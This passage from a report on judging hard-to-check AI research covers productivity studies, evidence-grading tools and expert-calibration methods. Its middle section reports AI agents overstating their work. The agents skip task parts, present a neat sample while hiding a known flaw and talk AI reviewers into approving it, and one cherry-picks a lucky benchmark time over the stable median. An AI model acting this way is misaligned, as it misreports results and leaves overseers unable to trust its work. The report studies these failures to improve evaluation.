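METR also doubted the survey because of an earlier experiment on how well people judge AI's effect on their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. This table shows what the results would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

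| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent, but even the lower end is far from what the developers believed. They got plenty of feedback on whether their code worked. To judge the effect of AI, they also needed to know how long the same task would take both with and without it, but they only ever saw one of the two. The researchers could estimate the effect only by comparing many tasks across both conditions.

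The developers may have been too positive because they enjoyed using the tools, but the outside experts, who hadn't worked on these tasks, were even further off. A shared expectation that AI saves time could explain both errors.

The slowdown estimate itself is out of date. In a follow-up with 57 developers and newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18 percent among developers from the first study and by 4 percent among new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, since some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

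METR (2025) found that AI slowed developers down and that they were bad at estimating their speed-up, and METR already considered the second finding more robust. But that finding comes from a small group, and METR knows of no other study that has compared estimates with measured results for the same people and the same quantity. Developers in 2026 have more experience with AI and may estimate their speed-up better.

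Their estimates have risen. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and let them work three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier experiment may have made them more accurate or too cautious, and their work may also differ from that of other groups. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, because people can use AI to quickly do a lot of work that isn't worth much. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' gains more accurately than the employees do.

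Replacing opinions with records doesn't remove the need for judgment. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before. If coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that the researcher's output has grown by

8^β

With β at one half, the result is 2.8. Kwa calls his choice of β uncertain, and values of 0.3 and 0.7 would give 1.9 and 4.3. The result falls to around 2 if AI writes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Counting lines of code is much easier than checking how much they contributed to research.

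### Work that looks better than it is

AI agents can also overstate what they have achieved. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that, in his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped parts of a task, played down problems and presented the work as finished. This happened mostly on large, difficult tasks and on work that a program couldn't easily check.

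In one case, Greenblatt had an agent build a set of questions that required several steps of reasoning. The questions accidentally included the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neat sample without mentioning any problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the mistake.

A second AI reviewer helped, but the first agent's write-up sometimes persuaded it too. Runs that cheated could get better reviews while achieving less. Greenblatt found that reviewers caught more cheating when he told them what kind to look for, but this does little to catch kinds that nobody has thought of. Measures he tailored to particular problems solved one about 80 percent of the way and another about 50 percent.

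These are one user's impressions, and he says he uses AI on unusually hard tasks, so difficulty could explain some of what he attributes to weak checking. He also can't always tell whether an agent was misleading him or had failed to notice a problem. But errors are easier to miss in work that is hard to check, so he may have underestimated how common they are in such work.

Anthropic documented a related failure in Mythos Preview. After the model had finished optimizing some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. A reader who saw only the best time would have overrated the result, just as a reader who saw only the best-looking of ten explanations would overrate that explanation. Anyone could expose the problem by running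 the code again, but there may be no such test for a study of how a future model will behave.

Greenblatt thought in April 2026 that these problems already did slightly more damage to safety research than to work on making models more capable. He expected the gap to grow as companies fixed the failures that customers notice. He gave a 70 percent chance that the particular problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on questions where even experts disagree. He was more confident that AI agents would stop leaving tasks unfinished for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

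### Can well-checked work improve the rest?

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would first automate the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check, then do a great deal of that research to improve how people evaluate everything else. Automated researchers could test ways of using AI to help human reviewers, study how behaviour learned on one kind of task carries over to another, and develop better tools for detecting scheming. If people know from such work that an agent is reliable, they have some reason to trust conclusions of its that they can't check directly.

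The first agents also wouldn't need to solve the whole problem. Carlsmith's target is an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which he thinks is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. Other sciences and AI companies' own research have similar evaluation problems, so many people will have an incentive to solve them.

He says this requires that the agents not be scheming, or that people can get good work from them anyway, and that developers allow enough time and money for the research. Help from other sciences could arrive too late if AI capabilities improve very fast. He also doubts that AI assistance can let anyone evaluate anything, and finds it hard to imagine average online workers successfully judging new research in string theory.

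Bowkis and colleagues want much of the same research but are less confident that it will carry over. An agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests may learn what makes models honest, or only what makes them pass those tests. Splitting a hard question into easier ones helps if people can judge the parts, but existing methods don't handle evidence that shares assumptions. In the worked example, people could have checked each of the ten studies perfectly and still got the final probability wrong by a factor of 900.

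The disagreement is therefore largely about whether skill at judging checkable research transfers to research that nobody can check, and experiments could provide some evidence on this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't, and research projects that finished after an AI's training data ends. An experiment could give non-experts and their AI assistants a collection of such studies, some of which share a hidden false assumption, and ask for a single probability. If the teams' probabilities were about right even when they had practised only on collections without such a flaw, that would support Carlsmith's view. If the teams became more confident with every additional study, as the developer in the example did, that would support Bowkis and colleagues.

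The test would need some collections with no hidden flaw, since teams could otherwise score well by distrusting everything. It would also use only questions that somebody can already answer, so a developer would still have to judge how far success on them applies to a model more capable than any expert.

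## How can one find the judgments that little or nothing checks?

The developer with ten favourable studies could have checked each one perfectly and still been far too confident, because nobody had written down that the theory all ten relied on could be wrong. People often make the least-checked judgments without noticing. A paper may describe its data and statistics at length but give only half a sentence to the decision to treat one thing as a measure of another. A reader can find many such decisions by working backwards from the conclusion.

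### A procedure for one paper, report or forecast

1. Write the conclusion as a sentence that could be false. "The model is safe" is too vague. "The model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 percent of conversations" is specific enough.
2. List every judgment that the conclusion needs. Start from the conclusion and go back to the raw data, asking at each step what somebody had to decide. Include decisions to leave something out.
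3. Ask the six questions in the table below about each judgment.
4. Reverse the judgments one at a time and see how far the conclusion moves. If a judgment is a number, replace it with the most distant value that a reasonable person would defend.
5. Rank the judgments by how far they move the conclusion, and begin with those near the top that have weak checks.

| Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|
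| What would show that the judgment is wrong? | Nothing that anyone can name |
| Who would see it? | Only the person who made the judgment |
| How soon? | After the decision that depends on it |
| Has such a check ever overturned a judgment like this? | Never, despite many chances |
| Does the check measure the target? | It measures something that usually goes with the target |
| How many other choices could the judge have defended? | Dozens, and the paper reports one |

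If a check has never overturned a judgment, the judgments may have been excellent, or the check may be unable to catch errors. Planting a few errors can help show which is true. The question about other choices concerns how much room a judge's wishes have to affect the answer.

A reader shouldn't add up the six answers, because one bad answer can make the others worthless, as it did for the physician who spread typhoid. Reversing judgments one at a time can also miss two assumptions that each support the conclusion without the other, since reversing either one alone changes nothing. It is therefore worth reversing judgments together when they seem to play the same role.

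### A worked example

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes stricter rules of evidence for the field and reports a small pilot study in which Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Nine papers discussed their remaining risks or limitations, four reported worst-case results, and one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

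For zero papers out of ten, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 27.8 percent. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research, "even under favourable assumptions about under-counting". The table applies the procedure to that conclusion.

| Judgment | What would show it wrong, and to whom | How soon, and has anyone tried? | Does the check fit the target? | Other defensible choices | Effect of reversing it |
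|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a paper cites no verification, nobody has verified its claim | A search for later replications, by anyone | Days; Navaie reports no search | Yes | Few | If others have verified five of the ten, the rate is 50% (24 to 76%) |
| The ten papers are typical of the field | A larger random sample, by any researcher | Months; under way | Yes | Many | The interval no longer describes the field |
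| Only replications, audits and outside attacks count as verification | Other researchers can object, but no observation would settle it | Unclear | No check to assess | Several, such as counting other teams' successful use of the method | The rate rises by an unknown amount |
| A rate below 28% is low | The rate in other sciences, visible to anyone | Weeks; not reported | Partly | No agreed threshold | The figure stands, but it may say little about alignment in particular |
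| The coder read each paper correctly | A second reader | Days; planned for the larger study | Yes | Few | If one paper changes, the rate is 10% (1.8 to 40.4%) |
| The interval formula is suitable | Anyone can recalculate it | Minutes | Yes | Two or three | With another standard formula, the upper limit is 30.8% |
| The mix of research areas is right | A count of published papers, by anyone | Weeks; not reported | Partly, as people disagree about what counts as alignment | Many | None, as the rate is zero in every area |

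The judgment at the top deserves attention first. A paper can't cite a replication done after it was published, so counting citations will miss later verification, however common it is. The interval doesn't cover this problem, because it accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. If the method catches half of all verified papers, the upper limit doubles to about 56 percent. Navaie's remark about under-counting is therefore too confident. None of this shows that verification is common, but a few days spent searching for replications of the ten papers would give a much better idea of how common it is.

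Nobody seems to have checked the mix of areas in the sample, which had four papers on RLHF, three on red-teaming, two on interpretability and one on robustness. The mix doesn't matter for this conclusion, but it does for another of Navaie's findings, that 40 percent of the papers reported worst-case results. Those were exactly the red-teaming and robustness papers, so equal numbers from the four areas would have given 50 percent. A reader therefore has to repeat the reversal step for each conclusion, even within one paper.

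### A typical weak point in each area

- In reward modelling, it is the assumption that the answer raters prefer is the one that serves the user. Developers can test this by asking again once people know what came of following the advice, as in the experiment with shoppers.
- In evaluation grading, it is the step from a score to an ability outside the test. Many benchmarks offer no evidence for it, but outside reviews like the one by software maintainers can supply some.
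- In interpretability, it is the claim that a label describes something the network learned and uses. Running the same analysis on a randomised copy tests whether the network learned it. Asking another team for a rival explanation tests whether the label is the only one that fits.
- In risk forecasting, it is the choice between listing steps to disaster and listing conditions for success. No future event will show which list was better, but forecasters can make the estimate both ways.

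These are typical cases, and a particular paper may have its worst problem elsewhere, such as the shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Tools that already exist

Researchers in several fields have built tools for grading evidence, and each covers part of the procedure.

| Tool | What people assess | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navaie's rubric | A paper's research practices | No replication, or no report of failures | A doubtful interpretation in a carefully documented paper |
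| GRADE | The evidence about one outcome | Indirect or inconsistent evidence | An assumption that all the studies share |
| NUSAP | A number in a calculation | Numbers with a weak basis | Choices that never appear as a number |
| Many-analyst study | Several teams' analyses of the same data | How much the answer depends on the analysts' choices | A flaw in the data that every team uses |

Navaie's rubric has eight principles: transparency, full reporting, claims in proportion to evidence, independent verification, preservation of code and data, red-teaming, accounting for uncertainty, and clear guidance on how to use the result. A scorer gives 0 if a practice is absent, 1 if it is partly there and 2 if the paper meets the standard, and chooses the lower score when in doubt. The requirements depend on the stakes. An exploratory idea needs little more than clearly labeled conjectures, a list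 of uncertainties and a conflict-of-interest statement, while a claim that justifies releasing a model should normally meet all eight.

Navaie also tried the rubric on eight influential papers, which were not a random sample. These are the average scores, out of 2, for four of the principles:

| Area | Papers | Full reporting | Independent verification | Red-teaming | Accounting for uncertainty |
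|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-teaming and safety evaluation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four groups contain only one or two papers, so their scores describe those papers rather than their areas. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the averages were 0.75 or 1 in three of them. Navaie may still be right that there was little independent verification, because a paper gets a 1 for strong checks by its own authors. The interpretability and robustness papers therefore had no independent check that met the standard. The RLHF group's average of 0.75 could come from three papers with a 1 and one with a 0, or from a 2, a 1 and two 0s, so it doesn't show whether any of those four papers had such a check.

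Medical reviewers use the GRADE system to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect. *Alcohol Consumption and Risk of Fractures*, a review that uses it, lists four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Studies that only observe people start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that negative studies went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect.

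Two features of GRADE would suit alignment research. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so good evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't raise the rating for its effect on deaths. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that guideline panels also use a different process to turn the ratings into recommendations. An evaluator could rate the evidence that a model refuses harmful requests separately from the evidence that it would behave well unobserved, and leave the release decision to a later step. The evaluator would rate down most evidence about future models because it is indirect.

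NUSAP is a system for describing numbers in policy research. Its name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Statistical tools "can only account for what can be quantified", as *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) puts it, so NUSAP adds a judgment of how people produced the number. In an example from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, experts score a figure for pollution from 0 to 4 on four criteria:

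- whether it measures the desired quantity or only a proxy
- whether it rests on direct measurement or on guesswork
- how rigorous the method was
- whether anyone has compared it with independent measurements

Dividing a figure's total score by the maximum of 16 gives its strength, but as with any total, high scores on some criteria can hide a low score on another. A figure that scores 3 on all four criteria has a strength of 0.75, and so does one that scores 4 on three criteria and 0 on independent comparison, which means nobody has ever checked it against anything.

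PBL also describes a diagram that plots each number's strength against its influence on the result, much as the procedure does for judgments. A weak number matters little if the result hardly depends on it. A wide spread doesn't necessarily make a number weak, because some quantities vary however good the research is.

In a many-analyst study, organisers give several teams the same data and question and let each team choose its own method. This directly measures how many defensible choices there were and how much they change the answer, which the procedure only estimates. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro worked a little like this, since a researcher using AI agents disagreed with a panel of engineers about how many tasks were broken. Agreement would have been less informative, because teams with the same training may make the same questionable choice.

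### Questions with known answers

Once a reader has found an unchecked judgment, they can look for a substitute for the missing feedback, such as testing the judge on similar questions whose answers can be checked. Roger Cooke and colleagues developed a method for this, the Classical Model, in the 1980s. Experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed questions" from the same field, whose answers they don't know but the organisers do or soon will. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should.

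An expert whose 90 percent ranges are accurate should miss about one answer in ten. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) give the example of someone who misses at least seven out of ten, which would happen to an accurate expert by chance about once in 110,000 tries. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. Researchers could tell which experts were accurate only because they had asked seed questions.

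One seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that the true number was 200, while the middle estimates of 48 experts averaged 533. Combining the experts' full ranges gave a figure close to 200, whether or not the better experts got more weight, so in this case asking experts how uncertain they were helped more than identifying the better ones.

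Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally. They calculated the weights from about 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better in 42 of the studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

But the score multiplies accuracy by how narrow the ranges are. The performance-weighted ranges scored higher because they were narrower, although they were somewhat less accurate, with an average of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. That may be a good trade for estimating food poisoning, but it is less attractive for a safety assessment, where the main worry is overconfidence.

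The test questions were also seed questions. Colson and Cooke say a true test is rarely possible, because people consult experts when they can't observe the answer. The studies had about 12 seed questions each, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is accurate.

Seed questions provide even less information if their answers depend on each other, as with the forecasting tournament's four AI questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction. Seed questions can show which forecasters are overconfident, but the tournament's results suggest they may not show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

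### Predicting other forecasters

Some forecasts, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented, have no outcome to score them against. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest splitting skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully has a reason to do the same.

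To test this, they had 1,284 people forecast ten things a few weeks ahead, including oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. Chance decided whether people could win a prize for being close to the truth, win it for being close to a panel of superforecasters, or win it in a lottery whatever they answered. This table shows how much more accurate the typical member of each prize group was than the typical member of the lottery group, in standard deviations:

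| Measure | Rewarded for the truth | Rewarded for matching the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimates (main measure) | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Full range of estimates | 0.29 | 0.19 |

On the main measure, the two rewards worked about equally well (p = 0.40). On the other measure, the reward for matching the panel produced about two thirds as much improvement as the other reward, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that people try harder when they expect someone to score them, even if nobody scores them against the truth.

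However, the panel's members were competing to be accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the experiment was therefore closer to scoring people against a good proxy than to true reciprocal scoring, and calls for tests in other settings. On a question about extinction, neither team's answers would ever be checked against the outcome.

Karger and colleagues describe how the method could then fail. Suppose three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million. They could also all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say zero, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. One forecaster whom the others know to be diligent can rule out the lazy answers, provided that everyone expects careful research to produce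 the same estimate.

Diligence doesn't remove a bias that both teams share. If the right probability is 5 percent and both teams honestly arrive at 20, everyone gets a perfect score. Where people disagree, a forecaster's best answer depends on whom they have to predict. A forecaster paid to match people who are very concerned about AI would give a much higher probability of catastrophe than one paid to match sceptics.

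In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose extending the approach to other judgments, such as which explanations are insightful, which questions are most informative and which precautions would most reduce risk. The same limits would apply to these judgments.

### Hiding information and fixing the plan

Blinded grading helps when the judge has a stake in the answer. An evaluator can remove the names of the models and mix a company's answers with its competitors'. This takes little effort, though the medical evidence on how much bias it prevents is mixed. Graders may still recognise a model by its style, so the evaluator can ask them to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

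A registered analysis plan helps when researchers could defend many ways of analyzing their data. They publish their main measure, their rules for excluding data and their planned tests before they see the results. Without a plan, someone who tries ten independent analyses of pure noise has about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

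The reciprocal scoring experiment shows why registering a plan matters. Its two measures of accuracy led to different conclusions about whether the method is as good as ordinary scoring. Karger and colleagues had registered the primary measure in advance, so they couldn't have chosen it because it gave the better result. Navaie's registered plan calls for at least 30 papers and two coders, so readers can see how far the pilot, with ten papers and one coder, falls short.

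Registration can't show that the chosen measure is the right one. A researcher who mistakes the clearing of a chemical for its reabsorption could register a plan based on that mistake and follow it perfectly. Navaie would require registration for many alignment claims, but says only later studies can show whether papers that follow the code turn out better.

### Do different people get the same answers?

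The procedure's answers are also judgments, so they can be biased. A reader who likes a conclusion may decide that its weak points hardly matter. A hostile reader can divide any argument into many small judgments and complain that nobody has checked most of them. The number of unchecked judgments depends partly on how finely the reader divides the argument, so it is a poor measure of a paper's quality.

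Two people should therefore make their lists separately before they score anything. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many judgments both have missed. Suppose one lists 12 judgments, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second person has found 8 of the first person's 12, or two thirds. If she has also found two thirds of all the judgments, the total is 15, and together the two have found 14. An overlap of only 4 would imply a total of 30, of which they would have found 18. These estimates will be too low if both people tend to overlook the same things, as colleagues often do.

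They can then score a common list separately and calculate their agreement, which will probably be moderate, judging by existing tools. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer's agreement with three colleagues on GRADE ratings ranged from a kappa of 0.5 to a perfect 1. For Navaie's rubric, a second coder scored three of the eight papers and gave the same score as the first in 83 percent of 24 cases, for a kappa of 0.79. That is encouraging, but with so few scores the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 64 to 93 percent, even before accounting for the scores coming from only three papers.

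Scorers should report their disagreements instead of hiding them in an average. PBL recommends diagrams that show the lowest and highest score on each criterion, so readers can see where the experts differ. Turning the scores into precise numbers can create false confidence. Researchers who estimate the environmental impact of products often convert pedigree scores into probability distributions, and *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026) warns that this conversion is itself a model, with assumptions and errors.

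### Do low scores predict reversals?

Scorers could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which judgments are fragile. Medicine provides a rare test of this. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) had pairs of researchers grade 160 bodies of medical evidence with a version of GRADE, and checked whether the estimated effects stayed stable as new studies appeared. Agreement between the researchers was 0.56. An earlier survey had asked producers and users of medical evidence reviews how often they expected estimates with each grade to remain stable.

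| Grade | Bodies of evidence | Expected to stay stable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | At least 86% | 71 to 76%, depending on the definition |
| Insufficient (the lowest) | 24 | 0 to 33% | 54% on the strictest definition |

The grades did little to predict which estimates would last. Someone using them to choose between an estimate that would last and one that would change would pick the lasting one about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. These figures are rough because the top and bottom groups were small. Stability is also only a proxy for truth, since an estimate can stay the same because every new study has the same flaw. But if trained reviewers with a detailed manual can barely predict which medical findings will change, a reader with six questions shouldn't expect to do much better without evidence.

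A similar test in alignment research would start by scoring several hundred judgments now and recording which ones people later reverse. Reversals alone would be misleading, because people rarely overturn a judgment that nothing can check, so the worst judgments might look the most stable. Papers with public code, whose errors are easier for others to find, might also have more known errors. This complicates one of Navaie's proposed tests, which would compare high-scoring and low-scoring papers partly by how often somebody corrects them.

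The researchers would have to search equally hard for errors in well-checked and poorly checked judgments. Navaie suggests using a lottery to choose some important claims for independent verification, so that laboratories can't avoid checks by presenting their strongest claims as less important ones. A lottery could also supply a fair sample for this test. If 10 percent of the well-checked judgments and 30 percent of the poorly checked ones were wrong, and the checkers found every error, the researchers would need about 60 judgments of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

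They could include only judgments that somebody can check with enough effort, such as whether a feature's label survives a comparison with random networks. For judgments that nobody can check, the score would remain a prediction based on the ones that can be checked.
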